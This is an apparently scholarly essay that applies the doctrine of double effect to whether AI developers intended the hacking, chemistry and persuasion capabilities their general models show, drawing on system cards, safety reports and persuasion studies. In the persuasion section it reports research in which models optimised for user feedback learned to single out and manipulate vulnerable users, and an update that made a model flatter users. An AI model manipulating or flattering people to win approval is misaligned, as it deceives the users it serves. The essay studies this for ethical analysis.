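# Intended and merely foreseen dangerous capabilities in general AI models

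## The doctrine of double effect and the defence developers draw from it

The doctrine of double effect is the moral principle that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a sufficiently good aim, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. Catholic theologians developed it, and most of its modern applications are in war and medicine. It also bears on the work of AI developers, who now build general models that learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, some of them dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives two clear examples. Systems that write working code also help people to write malware, and systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

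Developers often say that they never aimed for dangerous capabilities. For example, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) said that the company had not explicitly trained the model to break into software, and that this skill had come with general improvement in code, reasoning and autonomy. The paper offered this as an explanation rather than an excuse, but it could easily become one, because people commonly judge a harm more leniently when the person who caused it was aiming at something else. It is unclear how much leniency a developer can claim if it saw the skill coming and went ahead.

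### Intended and merely foreseen harm

The doctrine of double effect rests on a distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates with two imaginary bomber pilots. The terror bomber drops his bombs on civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. Even if both raids kill the same number of civilians and both pilots are equally certain of this beforehand, many people judge the first raid wrong and think the second may be permissible. The terror bomber intends the deaths as a means, because he expects them to break morale. The tactical bomber merely foresees the deaths, which do nothing to help him destroy the factory.

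A person can intend something in this sense without wanting it. The terror bomber may loathe what he does. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends the loss of the leg as a means, however much she regrets it. An outcome can also be "merely foreseen" when the person is certain of it, as the tactical bomber is.

The distinction goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that a private person may never intend to kill. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, he argued that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended, and that an act takes its moral character from what the agent intends. Someone who kills an attacker in self-defence intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully,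 whatever his intention. In the next article, on killing by chance, Aquinas added that a man who does something lawful without due care is still guilty if someone dies as a result. The doctrine therefore included proportion and care from the beginning, and a defence that appeals only to intention leaves them out.

Scholars dispute whether Aquinas held the doctrine that later writers drew from him. Mangan's *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) traces the dispute in detail. It depends on what Aquinas meant by the Latin verb *intendere*. If the verb covers only a person's ultimate end, then Aquinas allowed the defender to will the attacker's death as a means, and the passage does not contain the modern doctrine. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan replied that in the same article Aquinas lets soldiers and officers of the law "intend"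 a death for the sake of the common good, which is to intend it as a means. Mangan's reply is good, though the modern doctrine does not need Aquinas's authority.

Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), gives that modern doctrine as four conditions. A person may cause a foreseen harm, of a kind that it is always wrong to intend, if:

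1. the act is in itself morally good, or at least indifferent;
2. the agent does not will the bad effect;
3. the good effect comes directly from the act, and not by way of the bad effect;
4. the good effect is desirable enough to make up for the bad one.

Her own example satisfies all four. A car's brakes fail on a hill, with oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing ahead. If the driver swerves left, she will hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Swerving a car is not in itself wrong. The driver does not aim to hit the man, since she would still have achieved her aim if the car missed him. The children are saved by the car's change of direction, not by the blow to the pedestrian, whereas if she seized a bystander to use as a shield, the harm would be her means of saving them. Finally, several lives are at stake against one. If there had been only a dog in the road, the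 fourth condition, proportionality, would have ruled out the swerve.

Fuller statements of the doctrine add a duty of due care, which requires the agent to avoid or reduce the harm if she can still achieve the good. Uniacke's driver, for example, ought to sound her horn. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that agents must also accept some extra risk or lost benefit themselves to reduce the harm. The tactical bomber might have to fly lower to aim better.

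The doctrine does not permit a harm merely because nobody intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the contrary view first among three common misreadings and gives a good counterexample. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. The doctrine also has a strict form and a milder one. The strict form, from the Catholic tradition, never allows anyone to intend an innocent person's death. In the milder, secular form, a reason that is good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means. A developer who defends a dangerous capability as foreseen but not intended needs only the milder form.

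### Dual-use by aim and dual-use by ability

Writers on technology call things that serve both good and bad ends "dual-use", and the term implies a view about intention. John Forge, a philosopher of science with a chapter in the same volume as Uniacke, gives the example of ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as a fertiliser and terrorists have used to make bombs. On Forge's definition, a piece of knowledge, a technology or an artefact is dual-use if weapons were not its intended or primary purpose and there is either enough of a risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon or enough of a threat that someone will improvise a weapon from it. It follows, he says, that "the 'bad use' is always the unintended one". Weapons research that happens to yield a civilian product is therefore not dual-use in his sense.

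Forge limits his definition of "dual-use" to weapons because he expects other harms to be more controversial. That is too narrow for general models because it leaves out political persuasion, but replacing "weapon" with "serious harm" fixes this without changing the rest of the definition. The definition also requires that the developer did not intend the danger, so calling a model dual-use in this sense cannot be evidence that the developer did not intend it.

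Adam Briggle's encyclopedia article *Double Effect and Dual Use* also explains "dual use" in terms of the doctrine, as intended good effects and foreseeable bad ones. He points out that officials also use the term quite differently, for research that serves both industry and the armed forces. The US Department of Defense has run a funding programme under that name. Its sponsors want both uses, and nobody concedes that either is bad.

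Other definitions don't depend on the developer's intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats dual-use potential as inherent "regardless of researcher intent" and argues that safeguards should fit what the research could enable. In its example, an algorithm that lets a game character deceive players, so that they learn to spot deception, could also manipulate people's beliefs outside the game. The US government took a similar approach in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which made "dual-use foundation model" an official term. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that the term covers a model with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside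 it). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

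Executive Order 14148 rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A newer one, Executive Order 14409, uses the term "covered frontier models" instead, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as treating advanced systems as potential dual-use tools. According to the law firm Skadden's note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The official category has therefore narrowed to hacking, whereas the 2023 definition named several dangers. Under both the 2023 order and the newer one, the label depends on what a model can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by saying it had no dangerous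 aim.

### How developers train a general model

Judging whether a developer aimed at a skill requires some knowledge of training, because the answer depends partly on what the developer did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages. Developers first collect an immense amount of text and other data and filter it, and they can try to remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect. After weeks or months, the model has a wide base of information and patterns that no programmer wrote by hand. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model on examples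 from one field, such as radiology, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may be based on human judgements of which answers are better or, for tasks with verifiable answers, as in mathematics and coding, on automatic checks. The report finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

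Broad training uses wide-ranging text and tasks, and pretraining is the clearest case. Training is targeted when the developer chooses the data or tasks to produce a particular skill. Reinforcement learning that rewards working code of every sort is hard to classify as either.

### The foresight defence

With these pieces in place, the developer's plea can take the form of an argument, here called the foresight defence:

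1. The developer did not intend the dangerous capability.
2. Merely foreseen harm counts less against an agent than intended harm.
3. Another person does the harm, by misusing the model.
4. The good that the developer pursued was proportionate to the foreseen harm, and the developer took due care.
5. So the developer is less responsible for the harm than if it had aimed at the danger.

This reconstruction matches the doctrine only in part. Premise 1 covers the second and third conditions, and premise 4 covers the fourth condition and the duty of care. The reconstruction omits the first condition, on the assumption that training a model is not in itself a wrong kind of act. Premise 3 has no counterpart among the four conditions. In the standard examples, the agent's own bomb or car strikes the victim.

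Premise 1 raises a factual question, about which data, tasks and rewards the developer chose and why, and a conceptual one, about what it means to intend something. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, shows why the facts alone may not be enough. He argues that in every kind of machine learning, some person specifies the objective before learning begins, and that even next-token prediction is a stand-in that people selected. People also make choices about data, deployment and safeguards, yet hardly anyone in the chain intends the harmful output. A developer can therefore have intended a great deal without it being obvious whether that included the dangerous skill, and settling this requires an account of intention. Intending the skill is also different from intending the harm. A company might deliberately train a model to break into software so that defenders can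 find their weak points first, without wanting thieves to use it.

Premise 2 is a claim in moral theory, so no fact about AI could establish it. Thomas Douglas, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, offers a way to make it exact. He imagines a scientist deciding whether to publish a finding that has an even chance of a good use, worth 100, and a bad use, worth −100. If both count in full, the expected value of publishing is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as that of staying silent. Douglas then suggests that one could also weight outcomes by whether the agent intends them. If, for illustration, harm that the scientist merely foresees counts at half its size, the sum becomes 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, which makes publishing better than staying silent. Douglas takes no side between people who accept premise 2, who think the right weight for merely foreseen harm is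 below one, and consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone and so think it is exactly one.

The dispute over premise 3 is about causation and what one person owes because of another's choices. On the legal side, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it past its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation between developer and crime. The moral question is when a person who supplied the means is responsible for what someone else did with them. For Uniacke, the answer depends heavily on whether the supplier could reasonably have foreseen that use.

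Assessing premise 4 requires estimates of benefit and harm, a judgement about how to weigh them, and a record of the precautions the developer took or did not take. The estimates are likely to be disputed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will say even large risks are small compared with the benefits of AI agents. It warns against presuming that developers can forecast those benefits accurately while their lawyers argue that nobody could have predicted the harm.

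The doctrine concerns what an agent may do, while the defence's conclusion concerns how far an agent is responsible afterwards, so the step between them also needs examining. "Responsible" has more than one meaning. It can mean accountable, which is owing other people a justification for what happened, whether or not one is to blame. It can mean blameworthy, which is deserving criticism or resentment. In court it usually means liable, which is having a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. A developer can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. It might owe the public a full account of a harm for which nobody should blame it, or owe compensation under a rule that does not mention intention.

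## How chemistry, persuasion and hacking skill arise in training

The record of training supports premise 1, that the developer did not intend the dangerous capability, to different degrees for different skills, and sometimes for different models from the same company. The record is fullest for hacking, because in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI stated whether they had trained particular models for it. On chemistry, the companies publish test scores but little about training. The best evidence on persuasion comes from researchers who trained models to persuade people and measured how much difference the training made.

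### Hacking

Breaking into software usually takes two skills. An attacker needs to find a flaw, or vulnerability, in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. Defenders mostly need the first skill, so that they can fix the flaws they find.

Until Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues describe a test that used flaws an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147, all fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The team also ran both models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each could cause on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went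 higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues' explanation is that the improvements that make a model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. This is plausible, because a programmer repairing a flaw has to work out how an unusual input travels through the program and what it breaks, and an attacker needs to know the same things. But Anthropic's statement could still be true if a large collection of automatically checked coding tasks included security problems that nobody picked in order to teach exploitation.

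The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also sees hacking skills emerging more and more as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The success of a second company's model gives some support to Anthropic's explanation. However, the institute tests what models can do, so its view of the cause is an inference.

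A week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving other abilities alone. The announcement includes no measure of how well this worked. It ranks Opus 4.7 below Mythos Preview at hacking, but Opus 4.7 was less capable in general, so it might have ranked lower anyway.

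For its next two Opus models, Anthropic described a different policy. It said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided" training the new model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the document of test results that accompanied the launch in July, makes the slightly weaker claim that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. Intentionally avoiding cyber tasks requires a company to decide what counts as one and keep those tasks out of training, while merely not training on them deliberately requires no such effort. Both statements can be true, but a developer who wants credit for restraint has to be able to make the stronger one.

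Opus 5 turned out to be good at hacking all the same. The system card compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. These are some of the results, with the models' safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: share in which the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
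| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success, out of 250 | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages: share solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more informative for premise 1. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of both models' training, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold and the number of complete exploits in the Chrome test rose from 2 to 99. If Anthropic's statements are accurate, general improvement was enough to produce the skill even without cyber tasks in training.

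The comparison with Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Opus 5 nearly matched it at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), attributes this gap partly to Opus 5's lack of training on cyber tasks. But Mythos 5 is probably also larger, and a larger model might write better exploits even if both had the same training. Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5 with looser safeguards, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), attributes Fable's higher price to its being larger than the Opus models. The difference in training could also explain the gap only if Mythos 5 did train on cyber tasks, and Anthropic had said that Mythos 5's predecessor received no explicit training of that kind.

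The biology part of the same system card suggests another possible explanation. Anthropic asked an early version of Opus 5 and the finished Mythos 5 to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one, with 24 hours and a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 dropped part of the goal and delivered 17, unranked, and the other delivered nothing because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Yet Opus 5 scored slightly higher on a shorter protein-design benchmark, at 42.5% against 41.4%. So Opus 5 seems to have had trouble with long projects even in a field where Anthropic doesn't report leaving out training. Writing an exploit is often a long project too. Two runs of an early version are weak evidence, but they are enough to make the missing cyber training only one of several possible explanations.

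The gap did not appear in every test. The UK AI Security Institute tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight out of ten attempts. No model had completed the attack on a newer network with some basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one further than any other model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it had got inside. These networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody is defending them in real time. A model may therefore complete much of an attack without the kind of exploit-writing at which Opus 5 lagged.

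The lag did not last, whatever caused it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costing 40% less to run than Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test reported. Either Anthropic left cyber tasks out of this model's training too, in which case the omission delayed the Opus line's progress in hacking by about two months at most, or it included them and gave up the restraint it advertised in July.

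Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released in June, also explains the model's cyber skill as a by-product of general capability and not a result of targeted training. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits in the Chrome test and solved 3.3% of the simulated attacks, as one would expect if hacking skill follows general ability. A developer's statement that it did not train a model for a dangerous skill is therefore no guide to how dangerous the model is.

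OpenAI, by contrast, said in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that this coding model was the first it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The stated purpose was to help defenders find and fix flaws faster. It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has High capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition but could not rule it out.

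It is hard to tell how much the direct training added. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model matches its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately weakened programs to retrieve a hidden string. It scores 90%, up from 87%, at exploiting flaws in web applications. The launch announcement reports a larger rise on capture-the-flag challenges, from 67.4% to 77.6%. The system card counts a challenge as solved if any of a dozen attempts succeeds, and the announcement may use a stricter measure. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. Even so, these gains look modest beside the jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 in a model that its developer says it never trained for the purpose. The tests differ, so the gains can't be ranked, but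 they suggest that a skill can improve greatly without direct training and only slightly with it.

OpenAI welcomed hacking skill in its models even before it trained for it. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reported that the model had stronger cybersecurity capabilities than any it had released before. These had come with general gains, and the company presented them as a way to strengthen security at scale, while warning about dual-use risks. By June 2026 it was offering a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to trusted defenders. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) quotes the company calling it its "strongest model yet for finding and helping patch software vulnerabilities".

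### Chemistry

A model trained on a broad range of text learns a lot of ordinary chemistry, including how molecules react, what conditions a reaction needs, and how to plan a multi-step synthesis. Some of this is useful for making weapons. Filtering may remove the most hazardous material, but most chemistry is not hazardous in itself, and a model without any of it would be of little use to a pharmacist or a student.

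Such knowledge appears even in GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for programming and computer work. OpenAI treats it as High risk in biology and chemistry, as it does other recent models. The tests behind that label are mostly about laboratory biology. On questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, the model beat the median expert in the field, who scored 22.1%. On finding errors in published laboratory protocols, it did worse than the median scientist, who scored 42%. On unpublished protocols that experts had written from their own work, it scored about the same as OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2-Thinking. This knowledge much more likely came from the general model on which OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex than from an effort to serve customers who wanted help with viruses.

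Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5's chemistry skill both as a danger and as an achievement. In the system card's section on catastrophic risk, it treats the model as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold and that it applies the label conservatively. It judged that Opus 5 did not reach the next threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

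The system card reports the achievement more than 150 pages later, among the model's general capabilities. On Anthropic's organic chemistry test, Opus 5 scored 61.6%, ahead of Mythos 5 at 58.9% and Opus 4.8 at 50.4%. The test covers working out a molecule's structure from spectroscopy data, predicting the products of a reaction, and designing a multi-step synthesis. Anthropic had recently made it harder with problems that expert chemists recommended. The launch announcement lists organic chemistry among the model's most notable scientific improvements and gives the gain over Opus 4.8 as 10.2 percentage points, slightly less than the 11.2-point difference between the scores in the system card.

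Anthropic says that the life-science tests focus on abilities that drive beneficial uses in research and drug development, and that they complement the risk assessment, which focuses on misuse. The life-science tests give a score for useful chemistry, but there is no score for dangerous chemistry because Anthropic did no dedicated chemical-weapons testing on Opus 5, and the automated tests in the risk assessment all cover biology, from virology questions to the design of virus shells. Anthropic therefore inferred the chemical part of the CB-1 label from the fact that Opus 5 is broadly more capable than models that already had the label.

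That inference is reasonable, but it limits the foresight defence. Because Anthropic uses general capability as evidence of the dangerous capability, it can hardly present an improvement in organic chemistry as wholly separate from the danger. We cannot tell from the scores whether general chemistry and weapons chemistry are really one skill.

The same pairing appears in later models. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can help a person with basic training synthesise a known weapon. The model also leads on most of the company's life-science tests, including organic chemistry.

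None of this shows whether Anthropic trained its models on chemistry problems. A company can measure a skill without having trained for it, and most developers test for dangers they hope not to find. But Anthropic commissioned harder organic chemistry problems and advertised the improvement, so it plainly wants its models to be good at organic chemistry. There is no sign that it wants them to be good at making weapons, and it blocks requests for high-priority weapons content that has no legitimate use.

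### Persuasion

For persuasion, unlike hacking and chemistry, researchers have separately measured the effects of general scale and of training models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how much a conversation with a model changed that rating.

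Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference, raising the effect by as much as 51%. In one version of this training, a second model learned from earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The language model then wrote several replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Changing only the instructions given to a model raised the effect by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

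So a developer that only trains bigger general models gets some persuasive skill without aiming for it, and could get considerably more by aiming for it. That favours the foresight defence more than the hacking results do, since here the targeted version of the skill is clearly stronger. But the study's comparison of two GPT-4o releases complicates this. The releases, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by about 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Since these were two versions of the same model, the most likely cause is a change in post-training. OpenAI may not have been thinking about politics when it made that change. It could have been trying to make the answers fuller or easier to follow, and people may find such answers more convincing.

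AI has since become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study does not establish how much of this skill would arise without developers trying to produce it.

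By rewarding users' approval, a developer could train a model to influence people in ways that nobody specified. Suppose a company shows people two answers and asks which is better. It trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The company wants helpful answers, but it rewards whatever makes people prefer an answer, which can include flattery, a confident tone or agreement with what they already think. Training can strengthen these habits even if nobody writes manipulation into the objective.

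*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. Models trained to win positive feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in products.

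A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered and agreed with users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A model that agrees with everybody will persuade few people to adopt a new view, but it can make people surer of the view they have. OpenAI chose the reward deliberately, though it did not choose this effect.

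Running a covert influence campaign takes planning as well as persuasion, and Anthropic tests for it separately. It uses a "helpful-only" version of each model, with safety training removed or reduced, so that refusals do not hide the model's ability. In July, according to Anthropic, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below what it would need to run a campaign by itself, and the finished model refused such tasks. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. It placed Opus 5.5 between the two, only slightly below Mythos 5.1.

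### A scale of how far developers aimed at a skill

These cases fall roughly into five steps, from a developer that worked to reduce a skill to one that set out to produce it.

| Step | What the developer does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against | Tries during training to reduce the skill | Hacking in Opus 4.7 |
| Left out | Keeps tasks that teach the skill out of training | Hacking in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
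| By-product | Neither seeks nor avoids the skill, which comes with general ability | Hacking in Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5; weapons-relevant chemistry; persuasion that comes from scale or from rewarding approval |
| Welcomed by-product | Does not train for the skill but presents it as a benefit | Cyber skill in GPT-5.2-Codex; organic chemistry in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, unless Anthropic trained for it |
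| Targeted | Chooses data, tasks or rewards to produce the skill | Finding flaws in GPT-5.3-Codex; the models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained to persuade |

Some cases don't fit a single step. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a by-product, but welcomed it for at least one use. On the same day, it launched Project Glasswing, in which selected partners use the model to secure important software. Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, then chose to let all its customers use the model to find flaws in source code so that they could write safer programs, though it still blocks them from generating exploits. A company can therefore leave a skill out of training and still welcome part of it when it appears. GPT-5.5-Cyber probably belongs under "targeted", since OpenAI offers it specifically for security work, but a company can also make a specialised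 product by loosening a general model's safeguards.

Teaching a model to refuse does not count as training against a skill in this sense, because it changes what the model will do when asked. The finished Opus 5 refuses to run influence campaigns, but it may be about as able to plan one as it would be without the refusal training. This is why Anthropic tests a version without the refusals.

Outsiders cannot verify most of these placements. They can measure a skill, as the UK AI Security Institute does, but the same score is compatible with several steps on the scale. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic describes the training data for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, other datasets and text that other models generated. Nobody outside the company can check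 whether the coding tasks included security problems, or whether the model was rewarded for solving chemistry problems.

A company's claim that it left a skill out of training is especially hard to check, because it depends on what the company counted as training in that skill. Fixing a program that crashes on a strange input is ordinary software work, but it also gives a model practice in understanding flaws. A developer could keep thousands of such tasks, exclude anything labelled as security, and truthfully say that it had avoided cyber training. Measuring the effect of that exclusion would require training two models of the same size on the same material, except that only one would also get the security tasks. At this scale, only the developers can do that.

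## When an effect counts as intended

Even a complete record of a model's training would not settle premise 1, because a list of data and rewards does not show what the developer hoped to get from them. Philosophers have several tests for intention, but the "this" in "we did not intend this" could mean the general skill, such as reading and writing code well, the dangerous capability, such as writing a working exploit, or the harm, such as the theft of a hospital's records by someone who uses the exploit. Developers plainly intend the general skill, since they sell it, and hardly anyone suspects them of intending the theft. Premise 1 is about the dangerous capability, so a company that says it never wanted anyone to get hurt has not addressed it.

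Three imaginary companies make the tests easier to compare. Alder keeps hacking tasks out of training, but its model still learns to write exploits. Birch doesn't consider hacking during training, discovers the skill when testing the finished model, and sells it to security firms. Cedar chooses training tasks that reward working exploits. On the five-step scale of how much developers aim for a skill, Alder belongs under "left out", Birch under "welcomed by-product" and Cedar under "targeted".

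### Asking why

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a person acts intentionally when it makes sense to ask "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. Suppose a man is moving a pump handle up and down. He does it to pump water, he pumps water to fill the cistern of a house, and he fills the cistern to earn his pay. Each answer gives a further intention. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, points out that the man would have planned in the reverse order, starting from the pay and reasoning back to the handle.

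The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the harder version of the case, in which the man learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping for the money. He knows that he is poisoning the household, but he does not intend to, because poisoning them is not one of his reasons for pumping.

If someone asked Cedar why it rewarded exploits, it would truthfully answer that it wanted the model to learn to write them, perhaps so that security firms would buy it. The dangerous capability is therefore among Cedar's reasons. Exploits figure in Alder's reasons for its training run only as something to avoid. Birch would give different reasons for its two actions. It trained the model for coding customers, and it offers the model to security firms because the model can break into software. The weakness of the question is that it relies on the agent's own account, and a company's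 lawyers have usually reviewed its account.

According to the encyclopedia, the man at the pump poisons the household *intentionally*, although he does not *intend* to. Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* explains that we bring about intentionally both the effects we aim at and the expected side effects that gave us a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will leave footprints, but it would be odd to say that he marks the snow intentionally if nobody minds. If there was a reason to leave the snow alone, he does mark it intentionally, and others may ask him to justify it. In Duff's phrase, he intends to cross the lawn "despite the fact that" he will mark the snow. Likewise, once Alder knows what its model can do, it intentionally releases a model that can write exploits, even though it never intended the model to have that skill. So a company that truthfully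 says "we did not intend it" cannot also say that it happened by accident.

People's moral opinions also affect how they use these words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. If a man diverted a runaway trolley onto a track worker to save a rare wildflower, many people would say he intended the death. They would not say so if he had done it to save five other workers, although the death plays the same causal part in both cases. Anyone judging a developer after a terrible attack is open to the same bias. The bias may be weaker if they ask whether the developer intended the harm, rather than whether the developer brought it about intentionally. Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* reports that most people in Knobe's studies who said an agent brought about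 a side effect intentionally did not say the agent intended it.

### Planning for the effect

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) gives a different account, in which intentions are parts of plans that people form early, leave incomplete and fill in later. An agent who intends an effect in this sense works out how to bring it about, rules out other plans that conflict with it, and tries to achieve it, which normally means adjusting if the effect fails to appear.

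Peet applies the marks to a harsher version of the pump story. A billionaire pays Ben to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and carries on, because he will lose the money if he stops. On all three marks, he does not intend their deaths. He does not have to work out how to kill the family. He is free to take any option that would save them, provided the house still fills with gas. And he does not try to kill them, so if they survived, he would have no reason to try again.

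These marks work well for companies because they leave traces in budgets, meeting notes and changes to data. Cedar's staff have to find exploit tasks and decide how to score them. They will reject a filter that would remove those tasks, and if the model's scores stall, they will change the tasks or the rewards. Alder installs the filter that Cedar rejects. Birch shows none of the three marks during training, when it would have been just as satisfied with a model that could not write exploits. Once Birch has signed contracts with security firms, all three may appear within weeks.

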